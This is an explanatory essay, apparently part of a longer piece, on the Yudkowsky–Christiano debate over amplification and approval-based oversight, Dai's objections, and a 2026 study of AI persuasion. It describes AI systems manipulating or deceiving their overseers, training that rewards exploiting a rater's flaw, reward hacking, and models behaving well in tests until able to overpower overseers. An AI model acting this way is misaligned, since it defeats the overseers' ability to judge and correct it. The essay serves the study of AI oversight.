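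In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published his critique of amplification with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagined people with an IQ of 90 who each work for one day, and a much smarter system that is rewarded in training for getting high approval numbers from them. He expected this system to hack these people, "who are not secure systems".

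The arithmetic about Hugh supports him, since a long enough search will turn up a mistake even if the judge errs only once in a million, and a more capable system can find one faster. But the argument shows only that some level of ability is too much for a given judge. It doesn't establish what that level is or whether developers will ever need a system that capable.

An overseer can reward unwanted behavior without being persuaded to. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube. The overseer can easily check that the program solves the cube, but not whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals, so rewarding the solution doesn't discourage the signals.

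Yudkowsky also argued that a team of trustworthy members isn't necessarily trustworthy. If honest clerks each carry out one step of a huge calculation without knowing what it is for, their honesty can't influence the result, because none of them could recognize a harmful step. His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks. He chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to use it. He thought that agents who start the day knowing arithmetic and end it knowing algebra could invent the technique only by operating some larger process they don't understand. If that process searches for whatever earns its members' approval, the members are again weaker than the system they are judging.

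Christiano agreed that trustworthy members can jointly run a dangerous search, and said amplification works only if the team becomes more capable without running one. But he thought such searches come from specific pressures in a system, which designers can try to leave out. He saw the dispute as being about how far hard thinking can be divided into parts, and wanted to resolve it with experiments on simple tasks.

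Yudkowsky also had doubts about the starting point. He accepted that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy too. But exact imitation is harder than superior performance. People are smarter than a pocket calculator, for example, but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. He therefore expected any AI that could copy people closely enough to be powerful enough to hide things from them. The language models of the early 2020s wrote much like people without being superintelligent, which counts against the strongest form of this claim. That doesn't rescue the program, though, because a copy that merely seems human could still have faults people can't detect. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation.

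### Attacks that nobody plans

Christiano's main hope against an AI that tries to attack its overseer is that the overseer can be smarter than the AI and see some of its reasoning. But Dai points out that innocent thoughts might happen to trigger an error in the overseer, which suggests that these advantages won't help if the attack comes from the training process.

Suppose the furniture company's directors rate mergers with the help of software that misreads prices in Swiss francs and makes those deals look cheaper. The merger adviser happens to quote a few prices in francs, and those reports get higher ratings. Training strengthens the habit until every report is in francs. An inspector who reads the adviser's reasoning finds only harmless thoughts about exchange rates. The models that learned to mislead hurried raters may have done so in much the same way, without planning to, since the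 evidence of planning was weak.

Another researcher gave Dai several answers. Training changes a model gradually, so the overseer can look back through saved versions for the last one it could still judge properly, and developers can retrain from there. If it searches by repeatedly halving the range, it needs to inspect only about ten of 1,000 versions. The overseer doesn't have to identify an attack, because developers can train the model to be more transparent if the overseer is unsure. And an overseer that knows everything the model knows can't fall for attacks that depend on facts it doesn't know.

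Dai replied that ruling out one class of attack doesn't help much unless someone can list all the classes. A crude training process with enough computing power may search harder than the model would and eventually find every weakness. He also doubted that future training methods would stay gradual, because people sometimes see where a trend is heading and skip the intermediate steps.

The example of the francs favors Dai. The software misreads every saved version in the same way, so inspecting them can't show when things went wrong. The other researcher accepted that the method fails if training can easily reach a deceptive result without first producing anything that looks unacceptable, but he thought overseers might avoid this. The studies of model judges aren't encouraging, because in ordinary training small models found formulas that the judges favored.

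Designers could also have the system search less. Dai was much more optimistic about systems that learn their answers by imitation and use rewards only to keep their reasoning transparent. He had also suggested a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 10 percent of ordinary options instead of taking the highest-rated one. A quantilizer rarely picks an unusual option that fools the judge. But it also misses the best plans, and Dai asked how large a competitive disadvantage a developer could accept as a result.

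Dai also worries that AI could corrupt human values unintentionally. People's sense of right and wrong develops in familiar circumstances and may become unreliable in very unfamiliar ones. Suppose someone asks a well-meaning AI for help with a moral question, and it goes through thousands of arguments and passes on the most convincing. This selects for whatever persuades her, and some of those arguments will be wrong. Any AI that gives advice could do this, but the danger matters more for approval-based designs because the person's judgment is their target. If her values drift, her considered approval drifts too, and amplification could pass the change on to every later overseer.

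### Keeping the overseer ahead

Christiano's response relies on building agents in small steps. The team that oversees each new agent has to be only slightly stronger than that agent, so no unaided person ever has to judge a superintelligence.

The team also needs access to what the agent knows. In a 2022 debate, Christiano described a planner and a supervisor that are two outputs of the same neural network. Both learn from the same data and see the same results, so whatever helps the planner foresee the consequences of a plan should also help the supervisor judge it. He added that his own research concerned cases where this fails because the supervisor's answers don't use something the planner implicitly understands. The supervisor may also miss the same problems as the planner because they share a network.

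A stronger overseer costs more to run, but it can rate only a sample of the agent's actions. If it costs ten times as much per action as the agent and rates one action in 100, it adds 10 percent to the cost of running the agent. Both sides care a great deal about cost. Christiano thought that a method that made AI even ten times slower overall would almost certainly fail, whereas Yudkowsky would have considered one that made it about 20 times slower.

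Christiano would also have the overseer repeatedly search for situations in which the current agent would do something terrible, because sampling misses rare disasters. If each search has a 90 percent chance of finding an existing fault, and the searches are independent, the chance that ten searches all miss it is one in ten billion. Dai objected that an overseer could be good at this on average and still fail on the current agent, in which case repeating the search wouldn't help. Christiano answered that about half of the training tasks would consist of examining the current agent, so an overseer that failed on it couldn't do well on average.

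This answers the objection as Dai put it. But when a search misses an agent's fault, the result looks the same as if the agent had none, so training may not be able to correct the overseer's failure.

Christiano's expectation that mistakes will have mild effects also supports his case. A system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. This argument is convincing for random errors, but less so when a system searches hard for the highest rating, because the search selects the errors that inflate ratings most. Competition gives developers a reason to make their systems search harder.

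### What persuasion trials measure

The premise that overseers can stay ahead looks doubtful if AI is already better than experts at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that it is, from four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

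The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved participants, relative to control | AI's lead in points |
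|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within one study. In the same kind of comparison, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before they were coached. The debaters' improvement after coaching was too small to rule out chance. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with people.

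The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed.

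Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied. An overseer therefore can't rely on a sense of being lied to when trying to detect inaccurate claims.

Even so, persuading strangers about politics is different from deceiving a prepared overseer. Policy questions often have no right answer, and it can be reasonable to change one's mind after hearing many relevant facts. The participants also had no opposing adviser and no duty to find errors, whereas the furniture company's directors could take a week, read the contracts and hire someone to argue against the merger. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), though this doesn't show how much AI changed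 their views. The coaching taught debaters to persuade, so it isn't evidence about whether people can learn to resist persuasion.

An overseer may be more vulnerable in other ways. The models in these experiments followed general instructions and were not trained on the participants' reactions, whereas an AI that trains on approval gets feedback on what wins approval. Its overseers may also know much less than it does about the subject, and they may deal with it for months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect.

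When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is somewhat reassuring about lasting changes of belief, but it doesn't help much with oversight because a rating can influence training as soon as the overseer enters it.

Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages seems to be a practical but partial defense. The slowed AI still changed people's views about as much as the coached debaters did, and participants felt they learned less from it. Overall, the experiments make it hard to believe that an alert person can protect their own judgment unaided. But they don't test Christiano's premise, because his overseers would have AI help. The debate experiments address that more directly. In them, an opponent's help depended on the opponent noticing errors and the judge checking them. An AI assistant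 is another persuader, so the overseer also needs good reason to trust it.

### A weakness that other designs share

Christiano told Yudkowsky that the difficulties with his approach were "also problems for alternative alignment approaches." This is a good reply to anyone who would use human feedback to give an AI a fixed goal. Such an AI has a lasting reason to hide any error in its goal, while Arthur or an agent trained with MONA has less to gain from a long deception. The threat of manipulation is therefore no reason to prefer an AI with a fixed goal.

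But this comparison doesn't show that either design is safe, because the better one could still be too vulnerable to use. Christiano also takes shared weaknesses seriously. He wrote that if someone convinced him that overseers can't learn what their agents know, or that developers can't make agents reliable in the worst case, he would be "largely convinced" that he was doomed.

Some designs depend less on human judgment. The rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo could learn from an exact measure of success. Computers can also check some mathematical proofs. Eloquence doesn't help an AI in such cases, but few important decisions can be tested exactly. Developers could also abandon large-scale machine learning, though Christiano considered doing so a very serious handicap, or use approval only for work that overseers can check. The last option is the most cautious and probably sacrifices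 the most. It also requires restraint from competitors, and in 2022 Christiano expected that concern about the risks would delay development by only one or two years in his typical bad scenario.

Approval-direction might remain viable even if amplification fails. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* rejects amplification because its algorithms wouldn't work well enough to produce very powerful AI. It still sees promise in an AI that, like Alex, has an imagined overseer judge its plans. Yudkowsky's argument about teams of weak judges wouldn't apply to such a design, though the imagined overseer could still come to differ from the real one.

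### The facts in dispute

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether agents with limited understanding can together solve problems that none of them understands, without running a search that none of them can supervise. Researchers could test this by having people work short shifts on parts of a hard problem and checking whether they can both produce a useful solution and detect a harmful one. Success on simple tasks would support Christiano's view, but Yudkowsky could still argue that some problems can't be split into simple parts.

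It is also unclear whether an overseer can learn everything relevant that its agent knows. If the two share a neural network, the agent's knowledge is available to the overseer in principle, but the overseer may not use it. Researchers could test this by training the agent on facts that make a tempting plan harmful, then checking whether the overseer reports the harm when people haven't taught it those particular answers.

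Dai's objection depends on how common the overseer's hidden flaws are and how easily training finds them. Researchers could plant a flaw unknown to the overseer, then see whether inspecting saved versions of the agent reveals it before the agent learns to exploit it. They would need to repeat the test with many kinds of flaw and more powerful training, since catching one planted flaw is little evidence that inspection would catch others.

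Another dispute is whether developers will get a useful warning. Christiano expects that they can study reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether their remedies work before a failure becomes catastrophic. But he also described how training under human-level oversight might remove only the misconduct that such oversight can catch. An AI could then behave well in every test and fail once it becomes capable enough to overpower its overseers.

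Nobody knows how well a prepared overseer with AI help resists an adviser that has trained on that overseer's approval. A direct test would give overseers time, documents and an opposing AI, and measure what share of proposals with faults known to the researchers they approve as both AIs become more capable. If that share rises even when the opposing AI improves as fast as the adviser, there would be strong reason to doubt Christiano's plan to keep overseers ahead of the AI they oversee.
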